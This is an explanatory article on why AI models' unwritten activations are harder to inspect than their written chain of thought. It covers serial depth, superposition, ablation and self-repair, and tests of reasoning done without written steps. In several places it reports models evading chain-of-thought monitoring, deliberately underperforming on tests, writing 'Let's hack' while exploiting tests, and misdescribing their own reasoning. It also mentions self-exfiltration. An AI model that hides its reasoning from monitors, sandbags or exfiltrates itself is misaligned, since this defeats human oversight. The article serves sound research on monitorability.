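# Why the unwritten computation of AI models is harder to inspect than their written reasoning

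## What a model writes down and what it only computes

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Nearly all the leading ones are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A model can write intermediate steps in ordinary language before it answers. Anyone can read those steps, and AI companies already use automated monitors to check them for signs of misbehaviour. A model can also answer immediately, in which case all the work happens inside the network, as arithmetic on long lists of numbers that people can't interpret without special tools.

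Answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two facts in order, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model can reply "Austin" straight away, or it can first write that Dallas is in Texas. A reader sees the step through Texas only if the model writes it down.

### From text to vectors and back

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each vector then passes through a fixed stack of layers as a "residual stream". OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. The stream holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something,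 and adds the result back in. After any layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part reads information from the stream above one token and writes it to the stream above a later token. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. In the Dallas question, only attention can carry information about Dallas to the end of the question, where the model has to produce its answer.

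A network's activations are the numbers it holds at each layer and token position while it runs. The model turns the last layer's activations at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token. The run from input to next token is called a forward pass.

The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again. (In practice, it stores and reuses its results for earlier tokens, which saves computation without changing the outcome.) Much information is lost at this step, because thousands of numbers in the network's final layer are reduced to one choice from a list of tokens. If the list holds 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most 17 bits of information.

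When the model answers the Dallas question at once, it produces "Austin" in a single forward pass, and anything it computed about Texas stays in the activations. When it writes "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin", it makes about a dozen passes. By the time it has to produce "Austin", "Texas" is part of the input and enters at the bottom layer exactly as if the user had typed it. This kind of text is called a chain of thought, or CoT. Researchers first got it by asking models to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to produce it through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the result as a long internal chain of thought that comes before the reply to the user.

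The short answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin internally, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin and skipped Texas. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that such shortcuts are common. In one experiment it cites, performance on two-step questions fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed the questions that a direct association could answer.

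### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

The case for relying on written steps rests on a fact about the transformer's architecture that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) describes. The paper has about forty authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other institutions.

A model's activations form a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Within the network, information can move up from one layer to the next, but never down. Attention can also carry it right, from an earlier token to a later one, but every such move also goes up, because a layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A calculation in which each step needs the result of the last must therefore move up at every step, and it can't continue past the top layer. The model's serial depth is the number of such steps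 it can take before it has to write a token.

A longer question makes the grid wider but no taller, so the network can do more things side by side but can't do more steps in sequence.

Writing a token helps because the model takes that token as input to its first layer on the next pass. According to Korbak and colleagues, this is the only way information can get from later layers to earlier ones. A model with 96 layers that answers immediately must finish any chain of dependent steps within those 96 layers. If it writes 100 tokens first, the chain can run through 101 passes, or 9,696 layers, but it has to pass through a written token after every 96. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought (CoT) as a form of working memory, where the model can store intermediate results for later reasoning.

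Two-step questions like the Dallas one show the constraint even though they are short. Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Biran and others on why models fail such questions when they answer immediately. Often the model did identify the middle item (here, Texas), but only after the layers that could have used it to find the capital. When the experimenters copied activations from the later layer into an earlier one and ran the network from there, wrong answers could become right ones. Writing the word "Texas" similarly makes the middle item available to the earlier layers.

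A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* pointed out that a network can't use the same circuit twice in sequence within one pass. If it has to do a sum, check the result and then do another sum, it needs a second copy of its adding circuit in a later layer.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) connects this limit to computational complexity theory, which distinguishes work that many processors can share from work that has to happen in order. A transformer does a vast amount of shareable work in each pass but very little sequential work. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently can't be solved by any shallow circuit. One of them is planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. The more elaborate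 kinds of harm, such as a model copying itself out of a company's servers unnoticed, would also require planning.

None of this guarantees that a person can understand the text, since a model could in principle use words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learned to predict human writing and so tend to use words as people do. Training improves a network by tracing errors backwards through its calculations and adjusting every number along the way. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that in ordinary models this trace stops where the software picks a token, so training finely adjusts activations, but not written tokens, toward whatever is useful to the next layer.

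The readability of a model's written reasoning is only a tendency, so it is a less reliable basis for inspection than the model's architecture. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result, could make the written steps less legible as English. The architecture can also change. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that part of OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer, which runs a block of layers several times per token. This lengthens the sequence of computation the model does without writing anything down.

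### Needing to write and tending to write

The wiring argument covers only tasks that are too long for one pass. Current models also write out plenty of reasoning that they could have done silently, as with the Dallas question. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, when a model must write down its reasoning to finish a task, from propensity, when it writes the reasoning down because it usually works that way.

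How much an inspector can conclude from a clean CoT depends on whether the model had to write its reasoning down or only tends to. Suppose an inspector worries that a model planned to sabotage a piece of software, but its written steps contain no such plan. If the sabotage was too complicated to work out in a single pass, the model had to do some of the planning in the text, so the absence of a plan there is real evidence of innocence. If the model could have worked it out without writing, the absence shows very little. The tendency to write reasoning down still helps monitors catch misbehavior, since models that exploit flaws in a test have often written things like "Let's hack" along the way. But Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far has come from necessity and how much from habit.

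Models' habit of writing down their reasoning appears to be weakening. According to the Astra system card, the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what goes into its CoT, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. But Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require, according to OpenAI in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). What counts as complex is changing. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Two years earlier, a problem of that kind would have been a natural example of something a model must write out.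 A finding that one model needs written reasoning for a task may therefore not hold for the next model.

Even when a model needs its chain of thought (CoT) to reach an answer, the CoT can omit factors that influenced that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) gives the example of a model diagnosing a patient. The model may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units to reach the right diagnosis, but the patient's age can affect the answer within a single pass at the end without being mentioned. The same problem appeared in the paper's experiments, which counted a CoT as necessary when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that met this test, and the CoT almost never acknowledged it.

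Some dangerous actions may also take little reasoning, and no measurement of text can close that gap. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst ones require much reasoning.

### The comparison with human intuition

People also give answers they can't explain. Fabrizio Falchi, a computer scientist, applies psychologists' ideas about this to neural networks in the magazine *ERCIM News*. He cites Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who held that intuition is simply recognition and that we have no access to the processes by which we recognise a familiar face. He also uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic and unconscious, and System 2, which is slow, effortful and logical. On this view, a trained network is like a child who points and says "doggie" without knowing what clues they used.

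The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky drew a similar distinction in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), a paper about neural networks. He contrasts a conscious rule interpreter, which follows instructions in words, with an intuitive processor, which works by numerical activity too fine-grained to name in words. He adds that many people can access knowledge once it is put into language, and that different people can check whether a conclusion follows from it. An auditor wants both properties from a chain of thought, and activations lack them.

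A language model generates every token of its chain of thought (CoT) with a forward pass, using the same network in the same way whether it produces "Texas" as a written step or "Austin" as an immediate answer. It therefore has no second system that would justify calling the CoT its System 2 and the activations its System 1. Smolensky anticipated something like this when he proposed that rule-following itself arises from networks doing memory and language. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, classes all neural networks as System 1 and reserves System 2 for symbolic programs. This classification is at least consistent, but it doesn't help distinguish a written step from an unwritten one.

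A single written step can leave out much of the computation behind it. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and the two results combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The line "36 + 59 = 95" in a chain of thought would be correct, useful and checkable, but it would not show either path.

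The comparison also makes networks sound more closed than they are. An engineer who has a network's files can record every signal in it as it runs, then rerun it with one signal changed. Nobody can do either with the brain of a physician making a diagnosis. Falchi grants that one can monitor the flow of information in a network, but says that we still don't understand the process. That was fair and mostly still is, but Falchi is describing a process that is hard to interpret, whereas Simon was describing a lack of access.

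A more useful distinction for an inspector is between information that passes through the text and information that doesn't. The inspector has to apply it to each piece of information separately, because both kinds can contribute to the same answer. When the model has written "Dallas is in Texas" and then produces "Austin", it can use the written word "Texas". Through attention, it can also use the activations at "Dallas" and every other earlier token, including anything the network computed there but never wrote down. The text limits how long a chain of unwritten steps can get, but unwritten information can still pass from earlier tokens to later ones and affect what the model writes next.

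## Why activations are hard to read

An engineer with a model's files can print the activation vector at the last token of the Dallas question. It might begin 0.31, -1.07, 0.02 and continue for thousands more numbers. If the model reached Austin by first identifying Texas, something in those numbers represents Texas, but none of them is labeled. Several separate problems make Texas hard to find, and solving one doesn't solve the others.

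### Numbers without a dictionary

The word "Texas" means much the same in a chain of thought as in a newspaper, but the vectors inside a model have no such shared meaning. Training adjusts all the layers together, and a pattern of numbers stands for Texas only because later layers treat it that way, for instance by raising the score of "Austin". A model trained from a different random start would use different numbers to represent Texas. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that only a network's inputs and outputs have obvious meanings. Researchers haven't settled on the right unit of study for everything in between.

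The obvious unit is the single number. An inspector could go through the vector one number at a time and look for whatever makes each one rise. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, explain why this can fail even with two numbers and two features. (A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog".)

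Suppose the first number records French and the second records dogs. French text gives (1, 0), and text about a dog gives (0, 1). Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees. French text gives (0.71, 0.71), and text about a dog gives (-0.71, 0.71). The second number is 0.71 in both cases, so it seems to mix French and dogs. The two directions are still at right angles, and the network behaves exactly as before if the next layer's weights are rotated to match. The meaning is in the directions, and an inspector doesn't know in advance which ones to look along.

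Some parts of a network don't correspond to anything in the input. McGrath and colleagues found that late layers often lower the score of whichever token the model currently favours. An inspector searching for the word or topic that activates such a layer might never find one, because the layer responds to the state of the model's calculation.

### Storing more features than there are numbers

A vector of two numbers can represent only two features along directions at right angles to each other. To represent a third, a network has to let the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example in which three features have directions 120 degrees apart. The network stores a feature by adding its direction to the vector, and reads it back by measuring how far the vector extends along that direction.

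| Features present | Vector | Readings for A, B, C | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, -0.5, -0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, -1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, B and C each read -0.5 because of interference from A. A ReLU, a common network operation that turns negative numbers into zero, gives exactly the right answer here. When A and B are both present, each reads at half strength, so someone who took these readings literally would think both were only weakly present. A more elaborate decoder that searched for the smallest set of features that could have produced the vector would get this case right. When all three are present, their vectors cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that case from an empty vector.

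A network can tolerate such errors if the features are rare. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, and the network can represent three features with two numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments in which small networks were trained to compress a long list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list. The best a purely linear network can do is keep the few most important components. With a slight nonlinearity added, the networks stored more features than the vector had numbers. Nobody specified how the features should be arranged, but training produced the 120-degree triangle in some networks and pentagons and tetrahedra in others.

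Vectors in language models are thousands of numbers long, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with that length. This leaves room for a vast number of features, but they get harder to read as more are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a decoder that takes one fixed weighted sum per feature needs a vector whose length grows almost with the square of the number of active features. A decoder that solves for the set of active features each time needs a length roughly proportional to their number.

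The simpler decoder, a weighted sum, can also do a poor job of recovering a feature that the network stores. Suppose a network stores two rare features in a single number by adding 1 for one and subtracting 1 for the other. A ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but a weighted sum accounts for at most half of the variation in either, however rare they are. An inspector who tries only weighted sums and gets a poor score therefore hasn't shown that the information is absent.

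In these examples, someone chose the features and knows their directions, but researchers studying a language model have to estimate both from its activations. One method is to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features may not be single directions, since studies have found quantities that follow curves through the space and concepts that spread over several dimensions. Researchers don't yet know how common these are.

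If a neuron (one of the numbers inside a multilayer perceptron) responds to several unrelated things, that doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others on networks with enough room to give every feature its own direction. Some neurons in those networks still came to serve several features, simply because of their random starting values.

### How much a vector can hold

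A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a vector of 2,560 numbers and gets a ratio of about 2,700.

The vector takes up 131,072 bits of storage, but it must hold far less information than that. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of one vector as d × log₂ B bits, where d is how many of its coordinates carry information and B is how many different values each can usefully take. The capacity would reach 131,072 bits only if all 8,192 coordinates varied independently and the network could distinguish all 65,536 values that 16 bits allow for each. If 2,000 coordinates carried information and the network could distinguish 16 values in each, the capacity would be 8,000 bits.

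*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) assumes, more cautiously, that each dimension represents one independent feature that is present, absent or negated. A choice among three options carries about 1.6 bits, so a vector of 8,192 numbers would hold about 13,000 bits. Writing it out without loss would take roughly 780 tokens. Even this estimate assumes that every combination of features can occur.

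The input also limits how much information an activation vector can hold. The network computes its activations only from the text so far, so a vector can't distinguish more cases than the text does. For the Dallas question, which has about ten tokens, that is at most about 170 bits. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports measurements consistent with this limit, from a small Llama model and 262,144 passages of text. The estimated information in a layer's activations rose as the text got longer and then levelled off, as if each layer had a fixed bandwidth.

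A short text can still lead to a complicated calculation. Someone who knows every word of the Dallas question doesn't know whether the model looked up Texas.

For text, too, 17 bits per token is a maximum, and ordinary sentences carry far less. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that 110 to 281 bits could in principle fit into 7 to 17 tokens. In its experiments, plain-language notes took about 20 tokens to record each component of a system's state. Some of the redundancy in language makes it easier to read. A more compact code needed about half as many tokens, but the model reading it made more mistakes.

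An inspector also has many vectors to examine. In a 96-layer model with a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, saving the stream once per layer produces about 1.6 megabytes of activations per token. A 10,000-token answer produces about 16 gigabytes, while its text takes up about 40 kilobytes.

### When removing a part changes nothing

An inspector who can't read a component can still delete it and see what happens. This works badly when several components do the same job. Suppose part of a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of two inputs, and both inputs are 5. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 5, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, yet setting both to zero brings the output to zero. Testing pairs would catch this case, but a model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs, and more than two components can do the same job.

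Language models can partly compensate when one of their layers is disabled. McGrath and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before. The late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the answer's lost score.

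Some training methods switch off parts of a network at random, which would explain why a network learned to cope with damage. The model McGrath and colleagues studied wasn't trained that way, so they can only guess at the cause.

Each attention layer consists of several heads, which look up information separately. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single heads in models from several families while the models read ordinary text. They also found self-repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. A model could make up for almost none of a head's loss on one token, yet compensate so much for the same head on another token that it did better without it.

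Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to LayerNorm, a routine step that rescales the residual stream. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the vector, and the rescaling then enlarges everything left.

In the best-studied case, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has to finish the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads write "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name scores 2.57 points higher than the other, and that deleting all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

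Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be impossible to tell from an irrelevant component if the inspector examines components one by one in the intact model. If the inspector already knows the main heads, they can instead delete those heads first and then look for components that have become more important. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

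Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant parts that become active when the main ones fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think no dormant part becomes active. For example, if one component adds 10 points to an answer and a later one always subtracts a fifth of whatever the first adds, the intact network gives the answer 8 points. Without the first component, the second has nothing to subtract, so the answer loses 8 points instead of 10. The second component has followed the same rule throughout, but the smaller loss makes it look as if the network repaired a fifth of the damage.

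To test this, Ahmad and colleagues turned a signal down gradually instead of deleting it. A dormant backup should do nothing at first and then switch on, whereas a standing counterweight should respond in proportion to the reduction. In four models judging whether statements were true, they examined 81 components that the signal could reach. For 68, the response rose or fell steadily with the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example were also counterweights. In this study, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect.

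If this holds for other tasks, inspectors are better off than the Hydra comparison suggests, because they could measure a counterweight and correct for it. The evidence from other models is more mixed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads one by one from Pythia-410M, a small open model. The backup response grew as heads that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less, which looks like a counterweight. But cutting only the direct connection between the removed heads and the backups didn't reproduce the backup response, so an indirect effect was also involved. Either way, a small effect from deleting a component is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

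### There may be no short description to find

The discussion so far assumes that an inspector could describe the network's computation in a few lines. This assumption suits the Dallas question, where the steps are to look up the state and then its capital, but it suits arithmetic less well.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models answer problems such as 226 - 68. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as the answer being between 150 and 180 or the first number being even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many of these small increases add up. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

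In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers were enough to get the right answers, or 3,200 neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations. An automatic procedure could assign 91% of them to a recognisable pattern. Removing all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on the problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy didn't collapse because the patterns are redundant, with each problem fitting several of them.

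An accurate account of how this model subtracts would therefore be a list of thousands of small rules and their strengths. An inspector could check any rule on the list, but using the list to predict which problems the model will get wrong is much harder. Nikankin and colleagues first suspected that the model failed on problems with too few matching neurons, but the failed problems had more matching neurons on average. Those neurons had supported the right answer a little less strongly.

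Other researchers see more order in how models do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that a separate group of neurons works out each digit of the result, with all the groups working in parallel. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps, one of which believes that models follow algorithms and cites evidence such as heads that pass on the carried digit and a method that represents numbers as points on a helix. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the patterns themselves, and that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. Models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

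Models do at least seem to reuse their arithmetic rules across formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same sums as symbols, word problems and Python code. The models used a core set of neurons for all three formats, and these neurons mostly kept to the same kinds of pattern, so an inspector wouldn't need a new list for each format.

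In other cases, a model learns a shortcut when it could have learned a proper procedure. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer model from scratch to solve chains of additions and subtractions without writing anything. When the steps always came in the order of calculation, the model learned to work through them one by one. It got 99% right on problems one step longer than any in its training data, and nearly 90% on problems two steps longer.

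When the training problems came in mixed order, the model instead learned to ignore the variables and string the numbers together. This shortcut works if the problem subtracts only plain numbers, but fails if the problem subtracts a variable. For example, in the problem m = 16 - 5, z = 11 - m, b = z + 22, m is 11 and z is 0, so b is 22. The shortcut gives 16 - 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. On five-step problems in forward order, the model's accuracy was 92% with no subtracted variables, 20% with one, and at most 5% with two or more.

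Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in commercial models. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both of the later steps subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on these three-step ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models can do far more without writing out their steps. But inspectors still face the problem that a shortcut and a real procedure can give identical answers on most inputs.

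Training can also change how a model solves a problem. Pan and colleagues cite several studies in which a model memorised answers for a long time and then shifted quite suddenly to a general method. They also describe a small transformer, trained to find paths through a tree, that learned a compact algorithm which moved up the tree one level per layer. Networks do sometimes contain compact procedures, but an inspector can't count on finding one, and a finding about one version of a model may not apply to the next.

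### Several explanations can fit the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether an explanation of a network that passes every test would be the only one that does. They used networks small enough that they could list and count the possible explanations.

One of the networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function of two inputs whose output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and accepting either. Both methods give the same results through different intermediate steps, so explaining the network requires identifying which steps it uses.

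Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with the logical operation it performs. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which gives about 45,500 explanations in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be running. The two algorithms fitted in a total of 159 places, and both passed the standard test, in which the experimenter changes an internal value and checks that the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm.

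Many labels can fit the same neuron because someone has to choose the cutoff above which its activation counts as "on". For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. With a cutoff of 0.2, the neuron computes "or", but with a cutoff of 0.8, it computes "and".

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

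It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four input combinations, so an inspector has very little to test an explanation against, whereas a language model's behaviour on millions of prompts would rule out many candidates. The benefit of training on several functions also suggests that fewer explanations would fit a language model. But a language model has far more parts from which to build alternatives. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away at scale needs to show why.

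If an inspector only wants to predict or steer a model, any explanation that lets them do so will serve. Relying on such an explanation is riskier in a safety audit, because two explanations can agree on every tested prompt and disagree on an untested one. A model might refuse to help with a weapon because it recognises the danger or because it recognises certain words, and the difference shows only when someone asks without using those words. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from showing that some decoder does better than guessing to giving an account that correctly predicts the effects of interventions not used to build it. An inspector who wants to rely on an explanation in new situations needs evidence near the top of this scale.

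*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an explanation without first having to find it. This could help an inspector compare an updated model with one that researchers have already studied.

### What a complete record makes possible

There is also a good argument for the opposite view, that activations are easier to inspect than written reasoning. An engineer can record every signal in a network and rerun the network with one signal changed. McGrath and colleagues note that people who study cause and effect in the real world can rarely do either. Someone who has only the transcript can edit the steps the model wrote down, but not any it left out.

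Lin and colleagues tested whether their model stored the result of each step or just kept track of all the numbers. One problem began a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, which makes d equal to 15. They changed it to a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10, which left d at 15, and copied activations from the second run into the first. Copying them from the positions after the second step made little difference to the answer. It made much more difference when the new numbers changed d. The model was evidently passing on the value of d, which it had never written down.

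Naganna and colleagues did something similar with arithmetic problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The internal computation can also be concentrated in a few neurons. In each of the four models Ahmad and colleagues studied, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the true-or-false verdict.

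Text also leaves out a great deal. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on models that reason in vectors, picking a token can discard other plausible next steps or the model's uncertainty about which one is right. For example, a model could write the same sentence, "Dallas is in Texas", whether it was certain or had nearly written something else.

Activations aren't hidden from someone who has the model's files, but this complete record is most useful to an inspector who already has a question. In these experiments, the researchers had a specific quantity in mind, such as the value of d, and built pairs of inputs that differed in that quantity. Someone reading a chain of thought can notice a plan to cheat on a test without having thought to look for one, but nobody can skim 16 gigabytes of activations that way.

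By contrast, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater thinks that inspecting a model's internals may prove impractical on its own, because a large network's function is spread across so much of it. In an article for Warwick Business School, he writes that people can't inspect one another's neurons and have never needed to, even though they often make up reasons for their own actions without realising it. Instead, they ask each other for justifications and test them by changing an assumption, pointing out a contradiction, or returning to the subject another day. Chater proposes treating AI systems the same way, continuously and not just before release.

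Some of the evidence above supports Chater. Lin and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's internals. They found that it had trouble with subtracted variables by slightly altering the problems and comparing the answers, which is the kind of questioning Chater recommends.

He also acknowledges that a model's justification may have no reliable connection to the process that produced its answer, and that a system that intends to deceive could pass all the checks. He accepts that internal analysis still matters a great deal for the safety of powerful systems. A justification can be wrong without any deception. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. That method always gives the right answer, so cross-examination would not have exposed the false account. Anthropic's researchers knew it was false only because they had looked at the activations.

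## Measuring how much reasoning goes unwritten

Researchers use the term "no-CoT capability" for what a model can do without a chain of thought. An inspector needs to know this before deciding how far to trust a chain of thought that shows no problems.

### Asking for an immediate answer

The basic test gives the model the same problems twice, once letting it write as much as it likes before answering and once requiring it to answer immediately. If it solves 95 out of 100 problems with written steps and 40 without, it needs to write for roughly 55 of them. The tester should record which problems the model solves in each run as well as the totals, because an inspector will want to know which kinds of task the model can do without writing.

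Models don't always obey an instruction not to write out their reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to solve arithmetic problems without showing any working, but about 60% of its replies included working anyway. Discarding those replies leaves mostly easier questions, because models tend to write out their working on the harder ones. Opus 4.5 scored 67% on the remaining replies. The researchers then wrote the beginning of each reply themselves, ending in "Answer:", so that the model had to continue with a number. The written working almost disappeared, and the score fell to 57%. Outsiders can't always use this fix, because some companies don't let customers write the start of a model's reply.

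Memorised answers also inflate the score. If a competition problem and its solution were in the training data, a model can give the answer without working it out. Randomly generated problems avoid this, since the training data is unlikely to contain, for example, the product of two random four-digit numbers.

A score can just as easily be too low. Qwen3.5-397B, a model with public weights, got none of 1,000 four-digit multiplications right when Baherwani and colleagues gave it no examples. With ten solved examples in the prompt, it got 90.6% right. Ten examples can't teach a network to multiply, so presumably it already could. The same model scored 99.3% when the researchers used it through a commercial service instead of running it themselves.

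A model might also underperform on purpose. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends measuring capability without chain of thought only after substantial extra training on similar tasks. Without this training, an inspector should treat a model's score on immediate answers as a minimum.

The test rules out written reasoning, but an immediate answer may still take more than one forward pass. For example, the product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, which many models write as several tokens, and this gives them a few extra passes.

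### Combining two facts

The Dallas question requires two facts, so questions like it can show whether a model combines facts without writing out the steps. Suppose a model correctly recalls which state a city is in 80% of the time, and the capital of a state 80% of the time. If the two are independent and the model never fails to combine them, it should get 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the two-step questions right. A score of 30% would mean that it can often recall both facts but fails to combine them. A score of 75% would suggest that it has memorised some direct links, such as the one between Dallas and Austin.

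The 64% figure is only a rough guide, because a model that recalls one fact about a place is more likely to recall another. Suppose half the questions are about famous places, where the model recalls every fact, and half are about obscure ones, where it recalls each fact 60% of the time. It still recalls 80% of facts on average, but the predicted accuracy on two-step questions rises to 68%. A better method is to test each fact separately and keep only the two-step questions for which the model recalls both facts, so that most of the remaining errors are failures to combine them.

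In *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* (2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans ruled out memorised links by training models, including GPT-4o, on made-up facts. The models couldn't combine two made-up facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one they already knew. No text contained that combination, so the models must have done both steps silently. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model may store facts from brief extra training differently from facts it met many times in ordinary training.

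Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later tested models on questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4 got about 10% of the two-step questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, got 46%. Gemini's score rose to 60% when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. On three-step questions, the added numbers raised its score from 18% to 34%.

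### Meaningless tokens that raise scores

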